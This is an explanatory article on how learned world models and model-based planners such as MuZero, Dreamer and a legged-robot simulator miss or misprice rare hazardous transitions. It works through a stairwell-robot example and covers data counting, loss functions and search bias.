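# Rare transitions in learned world models and model-based rollouts

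## World models, imagined rollouts and rare transitions

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows an action. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions without carrying them out. This saves time and avoids testing actions that could cause damage or injury. The benefit depends on whether the model includes the outcomes that matter. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand attempts has almost no effect on a model's average accuracy, but it can still determine which action is best.

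The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns from the results of its actions. The state is the situation at one moment, the action is what the agent does, and the reward is a number that scores the immediate result, with penalties as negative rewards. A transition is one step, consisting of a state, an action, and the state and reward that follow. The same action in the same state can have several results with different probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards: Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … With γ = 0.997, a common setting, a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under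 a given policy.

An agent usually has only camera images and other sensor readings, which may leave out something important about the true state. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), therefore defines a world model in two parts. The first part builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions. The second takes that internal state and a proposed action and gives a probability distribution over the next internal state, the observation, the reward, any safety cost, and whether the episode ends. Researchers call the internal state a latent state when it is a compact code rather than raw observations. Using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction produces a rollout, a hypothetical future several steps long, which researchers call "imagined".

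Platt, in *Planning and Learning*, separates distribution models, which list all possible outcomes with their probabilities, from sample models, which work as simulators. If a fall has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a distribution model lists it with that probability, while a sample model produces it once in a thousand draws on average. A user who draws fifty times from the sample model will probably never see the fall.

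### Three uses of a model

The most direct use of a world model is planning at decision time. Before each action, the agent rolls the model forward under several candidate action sequences, compares the predicted returns and takes the first action of the best sequence. The agent therefore needs the model for as long as it runs.

MuZero, a DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans in this way using three networks. A representation network turns past observations into a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network predicts a value and a policy from each hidden state, where the policy is a first guess at which moves are promising. Monte Carlo tree search then grows a tree of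 possible futures from the present position, running most of its simulations on the branches that look good. The agent chooses among moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. The search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in, although MuZero had to learn its own model of play.

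Two of MuZero's design choices affect how it handles rare outcomes. Its hidden state is trained only to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, so the state can drop anything else in the observation. Its dynamics network is also deterministic, returning exactly one next state for each state and action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance transitions for future work. This restriction did no harm in Go, chess and shogi, which have no chance events, but it would matter for a robot on a slippery floor.

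An agent can also use a model to improve its policy on imagined rollouts, then act without consulting the model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. The two overlap in MuZero, whose search picks moves and, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out, also generates the targets from which its policy network learns.

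Dreamer is the best-known family of agents that learn in imagination. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced it, and *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) described its third generation. The world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). An encoder compresses each input into a latent state, a recurrent network carries information from step to step, and further networks predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The model and the policy together generate 16-step rollouts in the latent space, starting from moments in the agent's stored experience. A critic network estimates the return beyond the sixteenth step. The policy then shifts towards actions whose imagined return exceeded the critic's estimate. In the real environment, the agent samples actions directly from the policy without lookahead,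 so no later step checks for hazards that the rollouts left out.

In that third generation, training alternates with real interaction, so a fall missing from the rollouts may eventually happen for real and enter the data. Dreamer 4 avoids such falls during training but also loses this form of correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on a fixed dataset of play in the video game Minecraft. It learned to obtain diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training. They present the result as a step towards robotics, where it is often unsafe to let a half-trained policy act. That is a good reason to learn offline, but a hazard missing from the dataset can stay missing until deployment.

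More recently, robotics groups have begun to evaluate policies inside world models, since trials on real robots are slow and expensive. The policy receives a generated observation and issues an action, the model generates the next observation, and a judge scores the outcome. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) paired a video world model with a vision-language model as judge and reported a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) states that, besides producing good-looking video, a trustworthy evaluator must follow the policy's actions faithfully and give results that agree with real outcomes. A high correlation is good evidence that the evaluator ranks policies correctly by their usual performance, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents, because two policies that differ only in a one-in-a-thousand fall have nearly the same success rate, both in the model and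 on the real robot.

Some systems combine the last two uses. *Physical Canvas* (2026), a world model for robots that predicts touch as well as vision, can be used both to train a policy and to evaluate it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) counts it as an achievement of recent work that a single learned model can both improve a policy and check the improved version. This is worrying for rare hazards, because if the model has no falls in it, the policy learns that the stairwell is safe and the evaluation then confirms it. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that the value of such an evaluation depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test.

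### A robot at a stairwell

A small example shows how much can hang on one omitted outcome. A delivery robot can take a shortcut past an open stairwell or go the long way round. The long way pays 0. The shortcut pays 1 if the robot gets across, but with probability 0.001 the robot falls down the stairs and loses 2,000. The true expected value of the shortcut is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.001,

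so the robot should go the long way. Now suppose that the robot's world model omits the fall. The model predicts a safe crossing every time, it is right in 99.9 per cent of cases, and it puts the value of the shortcut at +1. The robot takes the shortcut. A planner that maximises expected return perfectly makes this choice, because the error is in the model.

A model can lead the robot to take the wrong route even if it doesn't omit the fall entirely. The two routes break even when the probability of a fall is 1 in 2,001, so understating the true probability of 0.001 by slightly more than a factor of two is enough. If the model instead puts the probability at 0.0008, it is still inaccurate, but the shortcut's estimated value is about −0.6 and the robot still goes round. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which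 one ranks first. The fall is a hazard in a corresponding sense, because its cost is large enough to change which action is best. Ordinary measures of prediction error do not distinguish decision-critical errors from others, so they can rate a model that blurs the wallpaper as worse than one that omits the fall.

The robot chooses as if it followed a rule that treats small probabilities as zero. People who defend such rules have to say where the cutoff lies and why, but here nobody chose one. The effective cutoff depends on the amount of data, the training loss, the size of the latent state and the number of rollouts, and it can differ between two hazards of equal probability. If one hazard fills the camera image and the other is a thin film of water, the model may represent only the first.

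### Three cases of rarity

"Rare" can mean that an outcome has a low probability given the state and action, or that it is infrequent in the training data. An outcome can be rare in one sense but not the other, and distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps separate the cases. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment, which more data do not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data or imperfect learning, and more data can reduce it.

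The first case is a rare outcome in a familiar state. The model has been trained on many thousands of the robot's crossings of the same dry floor, and in about one in a thousand, a wheel slips and the robot falls. The uncertainty about any single crossing is aleatoric, so more crossings will only improve the estimate of how often the robot falls. The model needs a way to represent the unlikely fall as well as the likely safe crossing.

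A common outcome in a rarely visited state is a different problem. Suppose the floor is rarely wet, but when it is, the robot falls on half of its crossings. The data contain only a handful of wet crossings, so the uncertainty is largely epistemic, and a few dozen more examples from wet days would help a great deal. Wang and colleagues add that the gap in the data may concern an action more than a place, since a dataset can hold many images of a scene but few results of one particular action there.

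Finally, the outcome may be absent from the data. Earlier robots may always have gone the long way, or they may have crossed a few hundred times and happened not to fall. Changing the loss function or reweighting the examples cannot recover a fall that nobody recorded. Either someone must supply that information from another source, or the system must detect that the situation is unfamiliar and act cautiously. It could plausibly do so if no robot had ever tried the crossing. It is less likely to after several hundred uneventful crossings, because the situation is then familiar and the data give no sign that anything is missing.

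Which case a builder faces depends partly on what the robot can sense. Suppose that the floor is wet on one crossing in 500, that half of the wet crossings end in a fall and that dry crossings never do. The overall probability of a fall is again 0.001. A robot that cannot detect water cannot distinguish this from a rare outcome in a familiar state, and its best policy is always to avoid the shortcut, for a value of 0. A robot with a moisture sensor can cross when the floor is dry and go round when it is wet, for an average value of 0.998. So some of what a model treats as chance in the environment comes from information that its state leaves out.

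### Where a hazard can drop out

Information about the fall can be lost at several points between the real stairwell and the robot's choice. Wang and colleagues trace failures through a six-stage loop that runs from data to feedback after the action, and they assign each failure to the earliest stage where something safety-relevant went wrong. Their rule is useful to a builder because repairs at later stages often cannot work. For example, even a cautious planner cannot take a fall into account if the information it receives leaves the fall out.

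A builder starts with the logged data, which may contain no falls, or too few risky crossings, for any of the reasons just given.

The form of prediction also matters. A model that returns a single successor for each state and action, as MuZero's does, cannot predict both crossing and falling as possible outcomes, even if it is trained on good data. Common training losses push such a model towards an average of the two.

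The latent state is another bottleneck. Because the encoder has to compress its input, it can easily discard a wet patch that covers a few pixels and seldom affects the reward. The model then treats wet and dry floors as the same. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

Even if a model gives the fall the right probability, its rollouts may still not include one. Fifty sampled crossings have a 95 per cent chance of containing no fall. Rollouts are also limited in length, so in a Dreamer-style agent a fall beyond the sixteenth step affects the policy only through the critic's estimate. Errors accumulate over a rollout because each prediction builds on the one before, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns in its account of Dreamer.

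The planner, or the procedure that updates the policy, comes last. It searches for high predicted returns, so it tends to find the places where the model wrongly predicts them, a problem known as model exploitation. It may also give a predicted fall too little weight. Dreamer 4 updates its policy using the sign of each advantage (whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected) and ignores the size, which keeps tasks with different reward scales in balance. Among worse-than-expected outcomes, a fall that lowers the return by 2,000 therefore counts no more than a delay that lowers it by 2.

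## Checking whether the training data contain the hazard

A model can learn about falls from its data only if the data contain some, so a builder can start by counting them. If each crossing of the stairwell ends in a fall with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N crossings contain no fall is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each crossing has a fall probability of p = 0.001, a dataset of N = 1,000 independent crossings has a 37 per cent chance of containing no falls. A fall probability of zero would fit such a dataset better than the true probability.

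A team with a fall-free log can use the same formula to find which fall rates to exclude. At 95 per cent confidence, it excludes any rate that would have produced such a log at most 5 per cent of the time. For large N, the highest rate it cannot exclude is about 3/N. This is the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends to drug-safety staff when a trial records no case of a side effect. The shortcut is the wrong choice when p is above 1/2,001, so the team needs about 6,000 fall-free crossings to exclude all such rates.

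| Crossings without a fall | Chance of such a log if p = 0.001 | Highest fall rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.25% | 0.05% |

At 99 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to about 9,200 crossings. Learning to predict the fall takes even more data. At the true rate, 6,000 crossings contain about six falls, enough to show that the hazard exists but very few for a neural network to learn from.

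### Why the true position is usually worse

The formula assumes that crossings are independent, but in logged data they rarely are. Suppose that, as before, half of the wet crossings and none of the dry ones end in a fall, but the floor is now wet for one whole day in 500. The overall fall rate is still 0.001. A robot that crosses 100 times a day logs 6,000 crossings in 60 days. If those crossings were independent, the chance of a log with no falls would be only 0.25 per cent. But all crossings on the same day share the same floor condition, so the log contains only 60 independent samples of that condition, and the chance that all 60 days are dry is 0.998⁶⁰, or 89 per cent.

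The policy that collects the data also matters. Operators mostly record robots that work. They may send the robot across only when the floor looks dry, or catch it whenever it starts to slide. Six thousand crossings without a fall then show that supervised crossings of dry floors are safe, but they put no limit on the fall rate of a planner that later crosses alone in any weather. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes that the 3/N limit also applies to subgroups, and applying it to the wet crossings quickly exposes the problem. If only 40 of the 6,000 were wet, the team cannot exclude a fall rate of about 7 per cent on wet floors.

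The count also depends on how completely events were recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. Similarly, a robot's log may contain no falls because, for example, the software stops writing when the robot tips over.

### A missing rule that the check could not catch

Even careful sampling can miss a hazard. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed this with code world models, in which a large language model writes the rules of a game as a program and a planner uses the program to search ahead. Because the world model is code rather than a neural network, anyone can read it and see whether a given rule is there.

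The language model received a description of the rules, along with records of about 40 games played with random moves. It wrote a program, and a sampling check compared the program's result for each move in those games with the real result. Any mismatch went back to the language model for correction. A program passed if it matched on every move.

The game was a chess variant on a 5×5 board, won by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random games usually end long before that, so the tiebreak decided only 2.5 per cent of them (76 out of 3,000), compared with about half of the games between competent planners.

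Aguilar Martín then left the tiebreak out of the description. A sample of 40 random games has a 36 per cent chance of containing none decided by the tiebreak, and a program without the rule can then match every move. Nine of 20 programs passed the check, all on samples where the tiebreak never came up, and none passed in the ten runs where it did.

To measure the effect of the omission alone, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote an agent with every rule except the tiebreak and played it 2,400 times against an agent with all the rules and the same search budget. The first agent's win rate was 0.404, counting draws as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both agents had all the rules. Yet the incomplete model was correct on at least 98 per cent of the states its planner visited. The nine synthesised programs had an even lower win rate, 0.345, probably because they also contained other mistakes.

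The expected harm from relying on a check of N random games is then

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ.

"Play cost" is the loss in win rate caused by the omission, here 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. "Rarity" is the probability that one random game triggers the rule, so a rarer rule has a lower "rarity". The expected harm is about 0.033 with 40 games and about 0.004 with 120. Only fresh games count towards N, because rechecking a corrected program on the same 40 games cannot reveal a rule that those games never trigger. The formula leaves out the harm when the rule appears in the sample but the language model still fails to write it down.

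The second factor follows from the no-event formula, but play cost is measured for a particular planner and opponent. However, Aguilar Martín proves an upper limit on it. If the same game is played twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct model and once with the incomplete one, the two games are identical until the planner first queries the model about a situation where the models differ. The play cost therefore cannot exceed the probability that the planner ever makes such a query. A gap in the model does no harm if the planner never queries it, but a check on random games does not show which situations the planner queries.

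Aguilar Martín tried several ways of supplying examples of the missing rule, and none restored it. In one attempt, the language model saw 54 real transitions in which the tiebreak applied and had 12 rounds of correction. The resulting program matched 95.9 per cent of the check but still lacked the tiebreak. Adding artificial positions made the results worse, and one program's accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent. The language model got the tiebreak right at the first attempt when the description included it.

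Each of these repairs used a single random seed, but a larger experiment gave consistent results. Two language models each wrote 20 programs, starting from 200 games and with new games drawn for every correction. All 40 programs lacked the tiebreak rule. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had never included the correct results. All 12 programs written after the messages were fixed also lacked the rule.

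This resistance to examples may be specific to language models that write code from a description. Training a neural network on a new example changes its predictions at least slightly, so examples of a hazard are more likely to help there. But the sampling problem applies to any learner, because a sample with no trace of a rule cannot favour a model that includes it. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it was rare in random play and important in competent play, and none of six other candidate rules had both properties. The experiment therefore shows that such gaps exist, but it is poor evidence of how common they are.

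### A walking robot with no falls in its data

A neural world model can have the same gap. The Robotic World Model (RWM), by Li, Krause and Hutter, is a recurrent network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, so that a walking policy can train on its predictions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the code, the trained model and the single data file that the RWM team released.

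The file's 10,000 rows cover ten episodes of simulated trotting on flat ground, 200 seconds in all, and the robot does not fall in any of them. The column that should mark the end of an episode is zero throughout, even at the ten points where the simulation reset the robot, so the lack of a fall flag is weak evidence. The contact readings are better evidence, since a thigh touches the ground in only one row. Because the rows are only a fiftieth of a second apart, ten episodes is a fairer sample size than 10,000 rows, and ten episodes without a fall cannot exclude a fall rate of 26 per cent per episode. Singh reports a similar counting mistake in the audit itself, where 3,200 overlapping test trajectories came from only four independent ones.

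Singh trained fresh copies of RWM's network on this file, trained policies inside three of them, and then ran the policies in a physics simulation of the robot. At most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but in the physics simulation the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained in the released model fell in 10 per cent of its episodes, although its imagined return was lower than theirs.

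Singh's diagnosis begins with the training data, which gave the part of the network that predicts falls no examples to learn from. Even when given the true history leading up to a real fall, this part predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands also lay about seven times as far from the training data as those of the RWM team's own walking policy. This is model exploitation, and a model that hardly ever predicts a fall does nothing to prevent it. The released model was not much better, missing all eight of its own policy's falls that Singh tested.

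RWM's successor, RWM-U, is meant to keep policies out of such regions. Its network has five output heads that each predict the next state, and the training procedure subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh's companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), measured how well this disagreement tracks the model's error. At 100 steps the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Errors grow along any rollout, so a count of steps would also correlate with them, but the disagreement ranked them better than the step count.

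The disagreement was far too small to serve as a standard deviation. About 68 per cent of outcomes should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6 per cent lay within the disagreement. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps to reach 68 per cent, so no single penalty weight can correct both.

This is partly because the heads share one recurrent state and 89 per cent of their parameters, which limits how their predictions can differ. The released evaluation code also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, so their differences never build up. Letting each head continue from its own prediction raised the figure from 4.6 to 33 per cent. Each head also estimates its own variance σ², but the expected training loss for a prediction μ and an outcome y is (μ − y)² + σ². This is smallest when σ is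 zero, so the estimate collapses towards zero during training, however noisy the robot is.

On the released model, a separate multiplier for each horizon brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation close to the target of 68 per cent. It worked less well for large errors, which matter most for a hazard. At 100 steps, 84 per cent of outcomes fell within two standard deviations instead of 95 per cent. All the measurements come from recordings of successful walking, which the released model may have trained on, so Singh's correlation of 0.90 is not evidence that disagreement rises before a fall.

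Singh next generated a much broader dataset of 6 million transitions in the physics simulation. Of these, 55 per cent came from the RWM team's policy, 25 per cent from 22 earlier policies, many of which often made the robot fall, and the rest from noisy or random motion. One model trained on this data was more accurate at short range than the released model, with lower error at 1, 8 and 100 steps on held-out physics data.

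The new data did not make imagined falls realistic. The RWM team's policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes in the physics simulation. It fell in none of its imagined episodes in the released model, but in 39 per cent of those in the more accurate new model. A policy trained on a version of the new model that had been trained half as much learned to end its imagined episodes after one step, because the disagreement penalty outweighed the reward for walking.

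Singh admits two design flaws that may explain some of this. The new models scaled the robot's state differently from RWM, and they trained for only a tenth to a fifth of one pass through the data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against collecting broader data. A later experiment avoided both flaws by briefly fine-tuning the released model on physics data. All 18 fine-tuned copies made better one-step and eight-step predictions than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk.

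Singh, an independent author, did the audit alone, and no other group has reproduced it. It covers one robot with one gait, using simulated data and a physics model Singh built, and none of the policies ran on a physical robot. It documents in unusual detail how a dataset without falls can lead to policies that fall every time, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### A procedure for the builder

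The builder should first list the hazards before opening the log, since searching the log can only find hazards already in it. For the delivery robot, the list might include slipping near the stairs, rolling over the edge while avoiding a person, and losing traction on a wet floor. The builder should also note how each hazard would appear in the log. A sudden change in tilt is a more reliable sign than a flag that the software may never have set.

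Next, the builder counts how often each hazard occurred and how often it could have occurred. If the data contain six falls in 6,000 crossings, the builder can estimate a rate and look for a training method that makes better use of few examples. If they contain no falls in only 40 crossings, the 3/N rule leaves a wide range of possible rates, and examples may have to come from elsewhere, such as a physics simulator.

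The builder then counts the distinct situations behind those numbers. Six falls on one wet afternoon count as roughly one example of a wet floor's effect, and 6,000 dry crossings in one building are weak evidence about another building. The N in the formula should be the number of separate days, floors or episodes. If more than one of these could plausibly govern the hazard, N should be the smallest of their counts.

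Finally, the builder compares the states in the data with those that the planner or policy visits. This step needs a trained model. The builder runs the planner in the model, records the states and actions the planner evaluates, and measures how far they lie from the nearest training examples. Singh's comparison with a trusted walking policy provides a scale for judging these distances. The builder also checks the commands this way, because only 12.8 per cent of the velocity commands used in Singh's policy training were close to a recorded command.

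If a reliable reference exists, even a few tests in the right places can help. In a second game, Aguilar Martín planted an error that affected only the final round, which random play reaches in about one game in 65,000. Checking 2,000 random games missed the error, but replacing one of them with a game played by a trusted planner exposed it. For a robot, the equivalent is to run a trusted policy in the model and compare the result with physics, although a team building its first model may not have such a policy. The builder should repeat the comparison whenever the policy changes, because a new policy may visit states that the old one never reached.

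## What squared error and Gaussian likelihood do to a rare outcome

Suppose the log does contain falls, about 1,000 in a million crossings of the dry floor. The model may still fail to predict a fall, because what it learns also depends on the loss function, the formula that scores its errors during training, and on the kinds of prediction it can express.

The simplest design predicts a single next state and scores it by squared error. Let Y be the robot's height after the crossing, μ the average of Y for this state and action, and m the model's prediction. Writing Y − m as (Y − μ) + (μ − m) and squaring gives

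E[(Y − m)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − m)²,

because the cross term averages to zero. The first term is the variance of Y, which the model cannot change. The second is zero only when m = μ. So the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, the average outcome given the state and action.

Let height 1 stand for "on the floor" and 0 for "fallen". The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is then 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, which puts the robot a thousandth of the way down the stairwell, where no crossing ever ends. Predicting 1 instead raises the expected squared error only from 0.000999 to 0.001, so the loss barely favors 0.999 over 1.

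The problem also arises beyond robots on stairs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who may wait, cross after the car has passed or step into its path. In that example, squared error can favour an average of these incompatible outcomes.

### When the average is good enough

Predicting an impossible state can still lead to the right decision. Suppose the model's reward predictor is linear in height, with reward = 2,001 × height − 2,000. This gives 1 for a safe crossing and −2,000 for a fall. At a height of 0.999 it gives −1.001, the true expected value, and the robot takes the long way round. But a small error in the predicted height can reverse the decision. If the model predicts 0.9996 instead, the value becomes +0.2 and the robot takes the shortcut.

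Suppose the reward head treats any height above 0.5 as a safe crossing. It gives the averaged state a reward of +1, so the possible fall no longer affects the decision. A termination head with the same threshold lets the episode continue. If these heads were trained only on real states, their training data contained only heights of 0 and 1 and do not determine their outputs at 0.999. A neural network's output at 0.999 will often be close to its output at 1.

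Each later step of a rollout takes the previous averaged prediction as its input. Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings in a row, so its chance of still being upright is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent. The model has learned to map height 1 to 0.999 and height 0 to 0, but it was never trained on an input of 0.999. If it is linear between those points, the predicted height falls to 0.905 and matches the true probability. If it treats 0.999 like 1, it returns 0.999 at every step, and the predicted risk of a fall stops growing after the first crossing.

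Even the linear model goes wrong when a later component applies a threshold. With a cutoff at 0.5, the rollout contains 692 safe crossings and the robot counts as fallen at the 693rd, whereas real falls would be scattered over the whole sequence. Such rollouts also don't train a policy in what to do just after a slip, because none of their early states represents a robot that has slipped.

### A single Gaussian

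Many world models predict a mean and a standard deviation for each quantity instead of a single number. Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability density that the predicted Gaussian (bell curve) assigns to the observed outcomes. The best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data. For the robot's height, the mean is 0.999 and the standard deviation is √(0.999 × 0.001) = 0.0316.

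The fall does influence this fit. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a single fall would add almost 5,000 nats (units of natural-log likelihood) to the loss, or about 5 nats per crossing when averaged over 1,000 crossings, so training widens the curve. But because a Gaussian has only one peak, it can account for the fall only by making every crossing slightly uncertain.

A height of 0.5 lies about 15.8 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of sampling anything that low is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶, so no practical number of rollouts will produce a fall. In nearly half of the samples, the robot floats slightly above the floor.

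With a linear reward, the Gaussian still gives the correct average of −1.001 and the correct variance, but it badly understates how bad the worst cases are. The worst 0.1 per cent of real crossings have a return of −2,000, while the worst 0.1 per cent of samples from the Gaussian average about −214. A model that can give each outcome its own peak, such as a mixture of Gaussians, does not have this limitation.

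### Likelihood does not ignore rare events

It would be a mistake to conclude that training by likelihood ignores rare events. Suppose that the model predicts a probability q of a fall and the true probability is p. Its expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property, that the true probabilities give the best expected score, is called proper. With enough data, a flexible enough model and training that reaches the optimum, likelihood therefore recovers the true probability of a fall, however small.

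Squared error is also a proper scoring rule when the model applies it to a probability. The value 0.999 is the correct probability of staying upright, even though it is impossible as a height. The predictions in the earlier examples go wrong because a single point or a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate outcomes.

A flexible model has a different problem, which is that the incentive to get a rare probability right is weak. The extra expected loss from predicting q instead of p is

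p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For p = 0.001 and q = 0.00001, the model understates the probability of the rare outcome a hundredfold, but its average loss rises by only about 0.0046 − 0.0010 = 0.0036 nats per step.

| Predicted probability of a fall | Estimated value of the shortcut | Extra loss per step, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (true) | −1.001 | 0 |
| 0.0004 | +0.20 | 0.0003 |
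| 0.0001 | +0.80 | 0.0014 |
| 0.00001 | +0.98 | 0.0036 |

A model with limited capacity can't reduce every error, and it usually has many things to predict besides the rare outcome. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Improving the prediction of each one by 0.0000003 nats gives the same total gain as correcting the probability of a fall from 0.00001 to 0.001. Training can therefore use the network's capacity to make the image of a carpet slightly sharper instead of correcting the probability of a fall.

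If a network starts by predicting a 50 per cent chance of a fall, its estimate will approach 0.001 from above, so stopping training early could leave that estimate too high. The greater danger is that the network will not have learned to distinguish between situations. In the earlier example, falls happen only on wet floors. The network easily learns the overall rate of 0.001, because every crossing contributes to it. Learning that wet floors are the cause is harder, because it lowers the loss by only another 0.0065 nats per step and only 0.2 per cent of the examples are wet. If training stops between these two stages, the network gives a wet crossing a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall instead of 50 per cent.

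Builders often decide when to stop training by watching held-out loss, which can favour the wrong model. If a held-out set of 1,000 independent crossings contains no falls, as more than a third of such sets would, the model that predicts 0.00001 scores better than the accurate one by about 0.001 nats per step. With 10,000 crossings, the accurate model's expected advantage of 0.0036 nats per step is still only about two and a half times its standard error. A proper scoring rule needs a test set large enough for an event this rare, as Wu and colleagues advise. They also warn against scores that keep only the best of many samples, because these hide the probability a model assigns to wrong outcomes.

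Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, provide indirect evidence for the argument that training on likelihood uses limited model capacity on details that matter little for decisions. They generated 1,000 small random environments and restricted the rank of the matrix from which each model computed its transition probabilities, so that the model could not represent every transition accurately. One set of models minimised the gap in log-likelihood from the true transition probabilities. Another used a corrected loss that scored only the effect on predicted value. The corrected loss gave the lowest error in value except in nearly deterministic environments. The experiment did not single out rare or harmful transitions.

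### How MuZero can price a fall it never shows

MuZero can account for the fall even though its dynamics network returns only one next state for each action. The transition has no target of its own (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), so the hidden state does not have to resemble a robot at any height. The reward and value heads learn from the actual outcomes of the shortcut, which were 999 safe crossings for every fall. They can therefore learn the average, −1.001, and the robot goes round even though no branch of the search contains a fall.

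Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic latent model exists that gives the correct expected value one step ahead in a stochastic environment. For example, if value varies continuously from −2,000 to 1 across the latent space, some point in that space has the value −1.001, and the dynamics network can map the shortcut to it. The proof does not show that training will find such a model.

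Several design choices can still remove the fall. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that MuZero predicts rewards and values as probabilities over a set of categories and trains them by cross-entropy, which is a form of likelihood. The average is then only as accurate as the small probability on the worst outcome, and training again gives only a weak incentive to get that probability right. Compressing large returns before training can also make the fall count for too little. If the model replaces each return with its signed square root, the average is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 44.7 = 0.954. Squaring this gives a value of +0.91, so the robot takes the shortcut.

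Several of MuZero's successors add a further loss that pulls the predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real next state. When this loss is squared error, it pulls towards the mean encoding, for the reason derived above. Voelcker and colleagues show that this agrees with the value objective only if

E[V(z)] = V(E[z]),

where z is the encoded next state and V its value. In general this requires value to be linear in the encoding, apart from a constant, just as reward had to be linear in height.

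Finally, the value head can only account for harm that the reward penalises. If the designers did not penalise falls, it cannot learn the value −1.001.

### Where the search goes wrong

Even if a model's value after the first action is correct, its values at later steps of a search can still be wrong. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with an example. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0. In the forest, the agent does best by hugging only the teddy, which gives 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home.

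Suppose the training data come from an agent that hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. A model that receives only the sequence of actions learns that "visit forest, hug" is followed by a reward of 1. A planner using this model therefore predicts a reward of 1 for visiting the forest and leaves home. In the data, a hug implies that the bear was a teddy, because the agent hugged only teddies. This inference fails when the planner chooses the hug before seeing the bear.

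The model weights each unseen intermediate state s₁ in proportion to P(s₁ | a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁), where a₀ and a₁ are the two actions and π is the policy that collected the data. To predict the result of a fixed plan, it should weight s₁ by P(s₁ | a₀) alone.

The same error can occur with the delivery robot. Suppose its wheels start to slip on one shortcut in 500. The policy that collected the data brakes when it detects a slip and otherwise keeps going. Braking prevents a fall half of the time, so one shortcut in 1,000 ends in a fall. MuZero can correctly value "shortcut" at −1.001. But every recorded sequence of "shortcut, keep going" ended safely, so it values that sequence at +1. If a slip without braking always ends in a fall, the true value of a fixed plan to keep going, even after a slip, is −3.002.

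Monte Carlo tree search averages the values it finds below each action. If the first visit to the shortcut returns −1.001 and the next two follow "keep going", the average (ignoring discounting) is (−1.001 + 1 + 1)/3 = +0.33. The two extra visits therefore worsen the decision by making the shortcut look better than the long way.

Rezende and colleagues observed this in the bear environment, where an exhaustive search misled the agent once it looked three or more steps ahead. They also found that MuZero did surprisingly well in stochastic environments, partly because the correct first value makes the search less likely to open the bad branch. The policy network also helps if it already favours the better action. Their remedy is to have the model also predict which action the data-collecting policy would intend at each step. For the robot, an intention to brake would show that it had slipped,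 so the search could treat slipping and not slipping separately.

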